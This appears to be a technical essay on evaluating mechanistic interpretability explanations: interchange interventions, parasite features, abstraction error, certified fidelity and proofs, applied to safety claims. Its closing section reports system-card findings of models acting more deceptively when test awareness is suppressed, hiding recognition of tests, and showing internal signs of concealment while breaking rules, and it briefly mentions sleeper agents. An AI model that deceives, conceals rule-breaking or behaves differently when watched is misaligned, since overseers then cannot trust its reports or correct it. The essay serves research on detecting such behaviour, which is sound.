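Researchers had argued about a similar problem before. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned of "interpretability illusions", in which a swap works by waking up a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. A network with three hidden units shows what they had in mind:

- D = X, but nothing downstream reads D
- E = 0 for every input
- K = X
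- Y = K + 2E

Suppose a network copies its input X to two hidden units, D and K, keeps a third unit E at 0, and outputs K + 2E. On real inputs, the output depends only on K. Now suppose distributed alignment search (DAS) proposes that the direction halfway between D and E stores X. Copying the value along this direction from a source input to a base input changes D and E each by half the difference between the two inputs, so E becomes (X_source − X_base)/2. The output is then X_base + 2 × (X_source − X_base)/2 = X_source, so the proposal passes every possible swap. Makelov and colleagues considered such explanations unfaithful because they rely on a direction the network doesn't use.

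Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, replied that relying on an ignored direction doesn't make an explanation false. Suppose a layer writes X into two units, A and B, and the next layer reads only A. The first layer stores X along the direction between A and B. A swap along that direction changes both units, and the change to A produces the right output. Nobody would call this an illusion, even though half of the swap is along B, which the network ignores.

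The example with A and B shows that Makelov and colleagues chose too broad a criterion, but the proposal about D and E is still wrong about how the network gets from X to Y. The two cases differ in whether the network uses the direction on real inputs. Fixing D and E at 0 never changes the output, whereas the output is lost if we fix A and B at 0.

Sutter and colleagues treat these illusions as a special case of parasite features. A parasite's discriminative direction can be one that the network ignores, but it can also hold information that the network uses for something else. For example, the network uses gender to choose between "he" and "she" but not between "is" and "are". A parasite's steering direction can also be active on ordinary inputs, whereas E is always 0 until a researcher intervenes.

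This difference affects which checks work. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* studies swaps that push a network into states it never reaches by itself. Checking for such states would expose E immediately, but it may miss a parasite feature, which can leave the network in a state it often reaches on other inputs.

### Several explanations for one network

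Even when each map is legitimate, the network may not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which found two incompatible algorithms with perfect IIA on one small network, distinguishes four ways this can happen:

- several circuits reproduce the same behaviour,
- one circuit has several interpretations,
- several algorithms align with the same network,
- one algorithm aligns with different parts of the network.

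The network with D, E and K is an example of the last. The variable X aligns with both K and the direction between D and E, with an IIA of 1 in each place. Researchers who found only the direction would have the right variable in the wrong place. If they set D and E to 0 to remove X, the output would still equal X.

A network can have more than one correct explanation. The four-bit neighbour network matches the hypothesis with two comparisons, and it also matches a coarser model that goes straight from the four bits to the answer. Both are true, because the coarser model only leaves out detail that the other includes. Having several explanations becomes a problem when they disagree about what an intervention would do, or would lead someone to change different parts of the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* raises the question of whether an explanation needs to be unique, since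 one that predicts and controls a network may be good enough for practical purposes. That seems reasonable, provided that someone has tested the predictions and control for the purpose in question, and not just measured the explanation's fit on the original swaps.

Parasite features can add to the problem of too many alignments, but Sutter and colleagues point out that the two problems are separate. A search could find exactly one alignment, and that alignment could still be a parasite.

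Comparing networks' internal activations can sometimes distinguish algorithms that their outputs can't. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first, and two count. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it, all with at least 96% accuracy, so the outputs were nearly identical. They then compared the variants' activations, again on the scale where 1 means indistinguishable. Variants of the same program scored high. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other, and only 0.01 with the counting programs. This method can show that two networks work differently, but it doesn't provide an algorithm for either one.

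### Simulated systems with known answers

It's hard to say how often tests accept false explanations of language models, because nobody knows the true ones. Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem by using ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are known. For example, the gas laws explain a simulation of gas particles, population equations explain one of individual predators and prey, and the heat equation explains one of heat-carrying particles. The other systems are a model of magnetism, a gene network, a small transformer compiled from a known program, and several electronic circuits, up to the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s.

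In six small tests, Méloux and colleagues compared 100 runs with the correct explanation and 100 with a deliberately false one. They counted an error as caught if the scores differed significantly. R², which Zhang's group uses for interaction explanations, is among the measures that did not reliably detect the false explanations, because each one either gives the right output on ordinary inputs or fails only under particular interventions. Méloux and colleagues' own measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE), has a full version and a version that leaves the unmapped variables alone.

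| Error | How the system works | False explanation | IIA | CAE, unmapped variables left alone | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | A resource also affects the final number of prey | Only the starting populations matter | missed | missed | caught |
| Backup path | Y = M or (A xor B) | Y = M, and A and B do nothing | missed | missed | caught |
| Wrong intermediate variable | M = 2X, Z = M + 3 | M = 3X, Z = ⅔M + 3 | missed | caught | caught |
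| False mediator | M = 2X + 1, Y = 3X + 2 | M = 2X + 1, Y = 1.5M + 0.5 | caught | caught | caught |
| Error in an unreachable state | M is only ever 0 or 2, and Y is 1 if M ≥ 2 | Y is 1 if M ≥ 1 | caught | caught | caught |
| Missing causal link | M = 2X + 1, Y = 1.5M + 0.5 | M = 2X + 1, Y = 3X + 2 | missed | caught | caught |

The third row is the clearest case of a wrong explanation with a perfect IIA. If we copy M from a run on 5 into a run on 1, M is 10 in the system and 15 in the explanation, but Z is 13 in both. Z matches in the same way for every swap. IIA compares only the final output, and although it requires a procedure for copying M, it doesn't require anyone to say which value of M in the system corresponds to which value in the explanation. CAE requires a translation between the two sets of values. If M is supposed to have the same value in both and we set it to 6, the system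 gives 9 and the explanation gives 7.

However, this explanation is false only under that translation. If every value of M in the system corresponds to a value 1.5 times as large in the explanation, the two agree exactly. IIA therefore failed to detect a mistaken claim about units. In other cases the intermediate variable is made up, like the comparison of bits 1 and 4 in the section on causal scrubbing, and no translation could make the explanation true.

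The first two rows show a more serious limit. The false explanations imply that the resource, or A and B, have no effect. An interchange intervention on the other variables doesn't test this, because it leaves the supposedly irrelevant ones at their usual values. The full CAE replaces unmapped variables with random values and counts any resulting change in the output as an error.

Two of the other verdicts on IIA seem to depend on how the researchers implemented it. In the last row, copying M from a run on 1 into a run on 0 gives Y = 5 in the system, while the explanation predicts 2, so IIA as defined earlier would detect the error. Swapping in values from real inputs could never set M to 1, so it should miss the error in the unreachable state. The random noise in these systems, or the choice of which variables to swap, may account for the difference.

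A drawback of CAE is that randomising unmapped variables can push a system into states it never reaches. This raised the error of the correct explanation in the test with unreachable states. Most units in a language model are unmapped, and randomising them all would disrupt far more than the behaviour in question. An author who meant only to leave those units unspecified would then fail a test of a claim they didn't make. Only two of the ten full systems, the logic circuit and the gene network, have unmapped variables, so the evidence for this part of the measure comes from those two and the small tests.

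CAE scores an explanation under a given alignment. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prevent someone from choosing an alignment map complicated enough to pass. They wrote their own alignments by hand, which removed the freedom that lookup tables and parasite features depend on.

The rarer an error is, the more interventions it takes to notice. In an experiment on a compiled transformer that ranks the numbers in a list, a false explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. As the lists grew longer and this became rarer, the number of interventions needed to notice the error grew in proportion. If an explanation fails on one swap in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 random swaps to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

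### A checklist of controls

No single control catches every kind of false explanation. The third control in this table is probably the most useful for learned maps, because it directly tests whether the search would also have found something that isn't there.

| Control | What it can expose | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same search on a network with random weights | Maps that do the computing themselves | Errors that depend on what the trained network has learned |
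| Learn the map on some inputs and test it on new words, values and prompts | Lookup tables | Parasite features |
| Use the same kind of map to look for an effect that makes no sense, such as a carry that adds 7 | Parasite features and overly flexible maps | False explanations that need no learned map |
| Remove the directions found, and compare the damage with removing random directions | Directions that the network doesn't use | A feature that the network uses for something else |
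| Check whether ordinary inputs already lie in the region that produces their outputs | Parasite features | Errors outside the directions examined |
| Compare activations after the swap with activations on real inputs | Pathways that are active only during the test | Parasite features that use normal states |
| Fix the translation of values in advance and compare the intermediate variables | Wrong or invented intermediate variables | Lookup tables that also get those variables right |
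| Change the parts that the explanation calls irrelevant | Hidden influences and backup paths | Errors in how the explanation describes the remaining parts |
| Test rival algorithms with the same kind of map and the same swaps | Scores that don't favour one algorithm | Algorithms that nobody has thought of |
| Swap several variables at once, and report how many swaps were run | Backup paths and rare errors | Errors rarer than the sample can detect |

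## What a measured score allows one to conclude

If an explanation passes these controls with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 98%, the score means only that the network and the high-level model disagreed on 2% of the tests. It doesn't show how large the errors were, or whether they occurred on ordinary inputs or only after swaps. Millière and Buckner give the usual interpretation, that the high-level model exactly abstracts the network at 100% and that a lower score measures how good the approximation is. However, we have already seen wrong explanations with an IIA of 100%.

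### Averages and worst cases

IIA is a mean, so many successes can outweigh a few serious failures. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the largest error instead:

d = the maximum of dist( τ(Solve(Nᵢ)), Solve(M_ω(i)) ) over all permitted interventions i and all background conditions.

If d is at most α, the high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction, and the abstraction is exact when α = 0. Researchers choose the distance, and can give a variable a weight of zero if they don't care about errors in it.

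Beckers and colleagues also define versions between the mean and the maximum. To see how they differ, suppose we test two interventions on the same 100 equally likely inputs. The first causes no error, and the second causes an error of 10 on five inputs.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean over both interventions and all inputs | 0.25 |
| Mean over inputs for the worse intervention | 0.5 |
| Chance of an error of at least 10 for the worse intervention | 5% |
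| Largest error | 10 |

A maximum can also be too strict, because it counts even unrealistic interventions. Setting a room to 70°F could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no heater does that. Beckers and colleagues therefore allow an intervention distribution, which assigns a probability to each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention. In the equality network, "the first pair doesn't match" corresponds to six activation patterns, and the choice of source inputs determines how often each one occurs in the tests.

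Even a worst-case error of zero doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) compares two simplifications of a model of smoking and lung cancer. The first has variables for smoking and a health index, and its error is 0.385. The second has a single variable with only one possible value, so it can't be wrong and its error is 0. The paper therefore proposes three further measures, one of which translates the high-level prediction back into low-level detail and checks how much is missing. To support a safety claim, the high-level model must at least give safe and unsafe outputs different values.

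### From disagreement to unsafe outputs

If the high-level model does keep them apart, a score can give an upper bound on how often the network is unsafe. We derived the three bounds below ourselves.

Draw an input at random and run both the network and the high-level model on it. If the network's output is unsafe, then either the model's output is unsafe too or the two outputs differ. Therefore

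P(network unsafe) ≤ P(high-level model unsafe) + P(the two disagree).

If the high-level model is never unsafe and the network disagrees with it on 2% of inputs, the network is unsafe on at most 2% of inputs. This guarantee is weak for a system that handles a million requests a day, because it allows 20,000 unsafe outputs a day. Most disagreements are probably harmless, so counting only those in which the network is unsafe gives a tighter bound. If one disagreement in 50 is of this kind, the bound falls to 0.04%.

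On the inputs tested, it is simpler to run the network and count the unsafe outputs than to rely on the bound, and the count can never exceed the bound. Rischel and Weichwald similarly point out in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) that someone who knows a model's task can judge it directly by how well it does that task. The bound is useful mainly when a computer can easily check agreement but a person has to judge whether an output is unsafe.

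The bound also applies only to the distribution tested. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, disagreement in use can be at most k times as high. With k = 5, 2% disagreement in the tests allows up to 10% in use. If an input appears in use but never in the tests, no such k exists, and the score does not limit disagreement on that input.

Researchers may also simplify an explanation in stages. Disagreement rates add up safely: if the network and a model disagree on 2% of tests, and that model and a simpler one disagree on 3% of the same tests, the network and the simpler one disagree on at most 5%. Other measures of error don't always behave so well. Rischel and Weichwald describe a model of two air conditioners and a room's temperature. With both units at their top setting, the temperature is above its lowest value 39% of the time. Ignoring one unit's influence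 reduces this prediction to 17% (by our calculation), and ignoring both reduces it to about 1%. (The paper gives 0.01%, but its own formulas give 1.2%.)

KL divergence, a common measure of the difference between probability distributions, is 0.22 for the first simplification and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together. Rischel and Weichwald prove that with their own measure, which is also a worst case over interventions, the value for the two together can't exceed the sum of the values for each. Their measure gives 0.20 for the first, 0.22 for the second, and 0.37 for the two together.

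### Ordinary runs can do worse than the score

Most interchange interventions put the network into a state that it wouldn't reach in normal use, while a safety claim is usually about normal use. Suppose a fraction p of the tests are ordinary runs, in which the base and source are the same input. Even if every disagreement happened in those runs, they could account for no more than the total, so

disagreement on ordinary runs ≤ (1 − IIA) / p.

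If the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 0.98 and a fraction p = 0.1 of the tests are ordinary runs, the explanation could be wrong on at most a fifth of ordinary inputs. For example, 10,000 tests would include 1,000 ordinary runs and 200 disagreements, and all 200 disagreements could occur in the ordinary runs.

When researchers draw the base and source independently, p is often very small. In the equality task with 81 inputs, the two coincide in one test out of 81, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0.02 × 81 = 1.62. Since no rate can exceed 1, the score alone doesn't limit disagreement on ordinary runs. Researchers can fix this with little extra work by testing ordinary runs separately and reporting their score next to the IIA.

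### Safety from the largest error

A maximum supports a stronger conclusion than a mean. Suppose a network recommends drug doses, and doses of 100 units or more are unsafe. The high-level model never recommends more than 80, so its margin, the smallest distance between any of its outputs and the unsafe region, is 20. If the network's dose never differs from the model's by more than 15, the network never recommends more than 95. In general,

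if the largest output distance is smaller than the margin, the network is safe on that domain.

This follows because an unsafe output would have to be at least the margin away from the model's output.

A mean distance of 15 would not be enough to rule out an unsafe dose. The network could be off by 10 in nine cases out of ten and by 60 in the tenth, where it could recommend 140 units. From the mean alone, we can conclude only that errors of 20 or more occur in at most 15/20 = 75% of cases (Markov's inequality). One of the measures from Beckers and colleagues would be much more useful, because it gives how often the error reaches the margin. If the high-level model is always safe, that frequency is an upper limit on the chance of an unsafe dose.

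Sampling can't establish the maximum error. If the largest error in 3,000 random tests is 15, we can be 95% confident that no more than about one case in 1,000 has a larger error, but the error in those cases could be 60. Ruling out such an error requires checking every case, as Geiger and colleagues did for the equality network, or proving a limit from the network's weights.

### How many tests a low failure rate needs

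The figure of one in 1,000 comes from the rule that after n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once q is larger than about 3/n.

To show that failures are no more common than 1 in 10,000, we therefore need about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and we need about 47,000 tests. The inequality used earlier for the IIA margins would require about 184 million tests to get a margin of 1 in 10,000, because it does not take into account how rare failures are.

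Like the margins for IIA, the rule holds only if the researcher fixes n in advance. It also requires tests drawn from the distribution the claim is about. In practice, researchers often stop when the score seems good enough or search for failures.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) requires a researcher to state in advance the distributions of inputs and interventions and how each test will be scored from 0 to 1. After every test, CIF gives an interval for the true average score. At 95% confidence, there is at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time without invalidating the result.

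The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all the looks at the data. The nth look gets 6 × 5% / (π²n²), which is 3.0% for the first and 0.8% for the second, and the shares for all looks add up to 5%. The resulting intervals are valid, but they are wider than necessary when the results hardly vary, because their width doesn't depend on how much the results vary.

The more efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each candidate failure rate m, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on the next result at odds that would be fair if m were correct. After each test, the money is multiplied by

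1 + λ(result − m),

where the result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ is the size and direction of the bet. If m is correct, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. CIF therefore rules out every m for which that happens. With m = 0.1 and the largest bet that Asiaee allows, λ = −0.5, each success multiplies the money by 1.05, and it passes 20 after 62 successes. Asiaee reports 64 tests for a flawless explanation, since the first bets are smaller. By the same calculation, certifying a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 60,000 tests without a failure, so the freedom to stop at any time roughly doubles the cost.

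Asiaee tested CIF on a network that recognises handwritten digits. He made smaller versions of a layer with 512 units and treated each as an explanation of the original. The best one kept the 256 units whose activations varied most. When each unit had a 10% chance of being part of the swap, its fidelity (here the same as IIA) was 0.990. The betting version needed 64 tests to certify that fidelity was at least 0.90, while the simple version needed 1,141. When the chance was 50%, the same explanation's fidelity was only 0.689, and none of the smaller versions reached 0.90. A certificate obtained by swapping few units is therefore not evidence of fidelity when many are swapped.

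He also applied CIF to five circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. Copying a circuit's activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one restored, on average, 96% to 97% of the preference for the right name. After 2,000 tests, the margin was about 0.005 with bets and 0.070 without. But the score counts anything above 100% as 100%, so a certificate for it can't show whether a circuit exceeds 100%, which Miller and colleagues found circuits for this task often do.

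CIF also lets researchers test suspected failures more often, and then gives those tests less weight so that the average still describes the original distribution. This didn't save many tests, and a method that learned from earlier failures needed more than ordinary random sampling. To show that a poor explanation's fidelity was below 0.70, random sampling needed a median of 88 tests and the method that learned from failures needed 118. To certify a good explanation, random sampling needed 1,217 and the other method needed 3,800.

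In 500 runs of each set-up, including one that checked the interval after every ten tests, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level requires, which is good evidence that the statistics are sound. Asiaee states that CIF doesn't establish whether the score measures the right thing or whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure. CIF would also certify a parasite feature with a high IIA. Researchers who test ten explanations and report the best one also need a correction. The simplest one allows each explanation a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%.

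### Finding the inputs on which an explanation holds

An explanation with a mediocre average may be almost perfect on some inputs and useless on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the inputs on which it works:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, and find a candidate alignment.
2. Swap the variable in both directions between every pair of inputs. Connect two inputs if the network agrees with the explanation both times.
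3. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Remove it and search again.
4. Train a classifier to recognise which group a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest fully connected group is computationally very hard, so the search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and adds one input at a time.

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(A and B) or C" and tested whether a certain location in the network stores the final answer. The IIA was about 0.78. Their search split the inputs into two groups by whether "A and B" was true. When it is false, the answer is C, so a location that stores only C passes every swap test within that group. When it is true, the answer is always True, so swaps within that group shouldn't change anything. The explanation failed on swaps between the groups, which suggests that the location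 stores C instead of the answer. We calculate that such a location would have an IIA of 0.81 if A, B and C were each true half the time, close to the measured value. Li and colleagues then repeated the search for "A and B" and recovered the whole formula.

The second experiment used Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. Each prompt lists ten people who fill containers with drinks, then asks who filled one of the containers. The proposed explanation is that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were connected, but the search found a group of mostly questions about the first three positions and the last one. Using only the position, one classifier selected inputs with an IIA of 90%. Another reached 98% using features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

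A high score within a group can also indicate failure. In the third experiment, a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS) searched for the part of Llama 3.1 8B that stores the language spoken in a city, with an overall IIA of 14.3%. It found one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But if both cities in a swap are English-speaking, the explanation predicts no change, so a swap that did nothing would count as correct. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that the method had not isolated language in general.

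### Why the chosen inputs need fresh tests

The search accepts only groups in which at least 98% of pairs pass, so a score of about 98% on those same pairs mostly reflects the search's own threshold. Some group will also pass by luck. If 24% of the pairs among 512 inputs passed at random, we would expect to find a group of about seven in which every pair passes. Luck could easily explain a small group, and the search accepts groups as small as two, but luck can't explain a group of hundreds.

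The solution is to fix the classifier before testing it on new inputs. Li and colleagues check their classifiers on inputs outside the original search. For such a check to give a bound on the failure rate, each new input should appear in only one pair. The 512 inputs in the Gemma experiment form 130,816 pairs, which aren't independent because a single troublesome input affects 511 of them. Using each input once gives 256 pairs, and if all of them pass, the failure rate within the group is at most about 1.2% with 95% confidence.

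That result would cover only swaps between inputs that the classifier accepts. It would also exclude every input the network gets wrong, because Li and colleagues remove those at the start to separate failures of the explanation from failures of the network. But in normal use nobody knows beforehand which answers will be wrong, so tests for a safety claim have to include the network's mistakes.

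## How close an explanation must be for a safety claim

Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety could require perfect faithfulness on some kinds of input, but they deliberately leave the details to whoever uses the explanation. The later work described in this section also gives no figure for how close an explanation must be to support a safety claim. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a readable stand-in for part of a language model faithful if its largest error is "sufficiently small", without saying how small. Asiaee's certificates show that fidelity is above a level the researcher picks.

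A single figure would probably be a mistake anyway, because safety claims promise different things. Take a network that recommends drug doses. Someone might claim that

1. it gives safe doses to the kinds of patient in a hospital's records,
2. it doesn't use patients' insurance status,
3. it won't give an unsafe dose to a patient with a rare combination of conditions,
4. an edit that should halve the dose for patients with kidney disease will do that and nothing else.

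The following table shows what each claim needs. The requirements are our own application of causal abstraction, not a published standard.

| Claim | Interventions | Similarity measure | Statistic and tolerance | Can an interaction explanation meet it? | Can a circuit meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe on known inputs | Setting the input to any value in the range | Distance between doses | Largest distance below the safety margin, or an acceptably low chance of reaching it | Only for masked copies of the inputs it explains | Yes, but only by comparison with the full network |
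| 2. Doesn't use a variable | Changing the variable everywhere the network stores it | Size of the change in dose | Largest change, close to zero | Only if the variable is part of the input | Yes, if it accounts for every place where the variable is stored |
| 3. Safe on rare or unseen inputs | Every input in the wider domain | Safe or unsafe | Worst case, no failures | No | Only with a proof |
| 4. An edit works as intended | The edit itself, on all kinds of patient | Distance from the intended dose | Success rate for the target group, largest change for everyone else | No | Yes, if it gives the edited part the right role |

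### Known inputs

The first claim requires interventions only on the input, because a hospital never sets the network's hidden units. An interaction explanation covers only masked copies of one patient's record. It adds little even for those copies, because researchers must run the network on every one of them to calculate the exact weights, and so have already seen each dose. Faster methods such as SPEX predict outputs for masks that nobody has run, but their predictions can be accurate on average and still miss an unsafe dose.

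A circuit could meet the requirement if its doses stay within the safety margin of the full network's doses. But researchers who run the full network to check this could look at the network's doses directly.

This supports the common objection that an explanation adds nothing to behavioural testing unless it also applies to untested inputs. The objection is correct for the first claim, where an explanation is useful only if it lets someone prove something about many inputs without running the network on each of them.

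### Variables that the network should not use

The simplest test of the second claim is to change the insurance entry in a patient's record and see whether the dose changes. An interaction explanation can support this version of the claim, because every AND term that contains the entry should have a weight of zero if the entry has no effect. But the network might infer who is insured from patients' postcodes and employers. Its internal variable for insurance could then affect the dose even if the entry doesn't, so researchers also need to intervene inside the network.

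Researchers testing whether a network uses a variable have to find every place where the network stores it. Suppose two units, I₁ and I₂, are both 1 for insured patients and 0 for others, and the network adds 5 to the dose if at least one of them is 1. For an insured patient, setting only one unit to 0 changes nothing because the other is still 1. A researcher who tested each unit only in this way would wrongly conclude that the network ignores insurance. Setting both units to 0 exposes the effect, and so does copying either one from an insured patient's run into an uninsured patient's run.

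The score should use the absolute size of each change, so that higher doses for some patients can't cancel out lower doses for others.

A circuit can provide some of this evidence if its doses match the full network's for each patient after researchers randomise everything outside it. The researchers would also have to show that no part of the circuit carries insurance status, which a sufficiency test doesn't show.

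A learned alignment map can also make an unused variable appear to control the output, as parasite features do. For this claim, that mistake is less dangerous because it leads someone to reject a safe network. The more dangerous mistake is to conclude that the variable is absent because a search didn't find it, since the network may store it in a form the search can't detect.

### Rare inputs and internal interventions

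The third claim is about inputs nobody has tested, so an explanation must hold beyond the tested inputs to support it. Supporters of interpretability can answer the objection about behavioural testing by arguing that internal interventions produce states that ordinary inputs rarely produce.

Suppose units C₁ and C₂ are each active for one patient in 1,000, independently of each other, and the network recommends an unsafe dose only when both are active. This happens for one patient in a million, so random testing needs about 2.3 million runs to have a 90% chance of finding such a patient. But a sample of 3,000 patients has about a 90% chance of including someone with C₁ active and someone with C₂ active. If researchers copy C₁'s value from the first patient's run into the second's, both units are active and the network recommends the unsafe dose.

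Researchers use the explanation to choose which units to combine. Without it, they would have to try all 499,500 pairs in a network of 1,000 units, and the total number of runs would rise from about 3,000 to about 500,000.

Swapping values between runs can create new combinations of values, but not new values. If a unit responds only to a secret phrase that appears in none of the researchers' runs, no swap will activate it. The researchers could set the unit by hand, but they would have to know that it matters and which value to use.

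The new combination may also be impossible. If C₁ is active only for newborns and C₂ only for pregnant patients, no patient activates both, and the unsafe dose is a false alarm. Researchers who find a failure through a swap therefore still have to look for a real input that causes it. Internal interventions can find failures that ordinary tests would miss, as the reply says, but passing many of them doesn't establish the third claim, which allows no failures anywhere in the domain.

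### Edits

To support the fourth claim, researchers have to test the edit itself. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) isn't enough, because a swap changes one run while an edit to the weights changes the network for every patient.

A safety claim also needs separate scores for the patients an edit should affect and for everyone else. Suppose an edit to a model is meant to change the dose only for patients with kidney disease, who make up 2% of all patients. An edit that did nothing would still produce the intended dose for the other 98%. For those other patients, the largest change matters more than the average, since an edit could leave most doses alone and make a few dangerous.

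A circuit can predict the effect of an internal edit if it gives the edited part the right role and includes any backups that would take over. An interaction explanation can't predict the effect, although comparing a patient's interactions before and after the edit can help describe that effect.

An edit can succeed even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Sutter and colleagues found a parasite feature in Llama 3.1 that could change the answer to a sum by 10, as intended. That would be enough for someone who wanted only to change the answer. But removing the feature left the model's addition almost intact, so it would be useless to someone who wanted to stop the model from carrying.

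Behavioural tests can also check an edited network. Researchers can use the explanation to choose the edit and predict which side effects to look for.

### Proofs built from explanations

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

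The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. When a number goes up by 1, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 relative to the others. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof, which use this explanation to different degrees.

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
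| Run only simple sequences | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of sums | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second proof uses the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that contain the same numbers. This makes the proof take about 4 million times less computation than running every input. However, it shows only that the network is wrong on at most 4.7% of inputs, which is nearly 60 times the real error rate of 0.08%. It therefore couldn't support a safety claim that the error rate is at most 1%, even though that claim would be true of the average network.

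The bounds are loose because the proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover, whereas causal scrubbing replaces the unexplained parts with random values. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to the right answer's score for even numbers and 0 for odd numbers, and another part adds −9 for even numbers and 1 for odd numbers. The total is always 1, so the network is always right. But a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gets 0 − 9 = −9, and can't guarantee that any answer is correct. The last two rows of the table differ in how well the proof avoids combining worst cases that can't occur together.

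Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for networks that fitted the explanation better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes such proofs as a way to evaluate any mechanistic explanation. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a tight bound, although shorter proofs usually give looser bounds.

Deeper networks make the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to build each proof from a crosscoder instead of writing it by hand. A crosscoder describes the activations in many layers with one shared list of features. At each layer, the limit on the error is the previous layer's limit multiplied by how much the layer can amplify an error, plus any new error. If every layer can double an error and adds a new error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times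 the error from one layer.

In experiments on small language models, the method gave a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer but not for a full model. The paper calls the procedure "not yet practically applicable to large models". It also reports initial findings that feature interactions are significant in sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Studying these interactions could help researchers look for rare failures even without a proof.

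Other researchers prove that a circuit agrees with the full network or with a symbolic program. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that checks logical statements, to determine whether a circuit always makes the same decision as a short symbolic program. If it doesn't, the solver can return a counterexample. The guarantee covers only the domain the researchers declare. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proofs of accuracy and verified circuits remain limited to small models because the techniques are hard to scale.

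*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit stays the same after a limited number of changes to the examples used to find it. This does not show that the circuit is correct, because a method could find the same wrong circuit every time. The paper also warns that people could mistake certified explanations for complete ones.

Ladner and Althoff worked with language models of up to about 2 billion parameters. They certified the largest difference between part of a layer and a more readable replacement for it, such as a sparse autoencoder, over a region that covers small changes in wording. In layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified difference for the sparse autoencoder was typically below 1 in every coordinate. But changes in wording moved the model's activations by about as much, so the error could be as large as the changes the replacement is supposed to explain. The certified difference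 was larger in later layers.

Retraining the replacement for layer 6 lowered the certified limit by about 90%. Even then, only 2 or 3 of a sentence's 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases. Each certificate also covers only one layer, because the method doesn't yet scale to a whole language model.

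### Interpretability in system cards and safety cases

Developers already use interpretability to assess new models. The clearest examples are in Anthropic's system cards, which describe the company's tests of each model. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness (its recognition that it is being tested).

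A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so testers want to know what it would do otherwise. By suppressing the model's representation of being tested, they try to put it into a state that test prompts rarely produce. According to the April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7, this increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in recent earlier models, which running the same prompts without the intervention could not have shown.

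The conclusion still depends on an explanation, because testers have to know that the representation is labeled correctly and that suppressing it doesn't cause deception in some other way. The fourth claim has these same requirements, so comparing the result with the effect of suppressing random directions would help.

Other cards report what a model represents while it acts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports interpretability evidence that the model is aware when its actions are transgressive, and that it doesn't always say so when it recognises a test. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes internal signs of concealment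 when the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of it. Interpretability researchers also helped review that model before its internal release.

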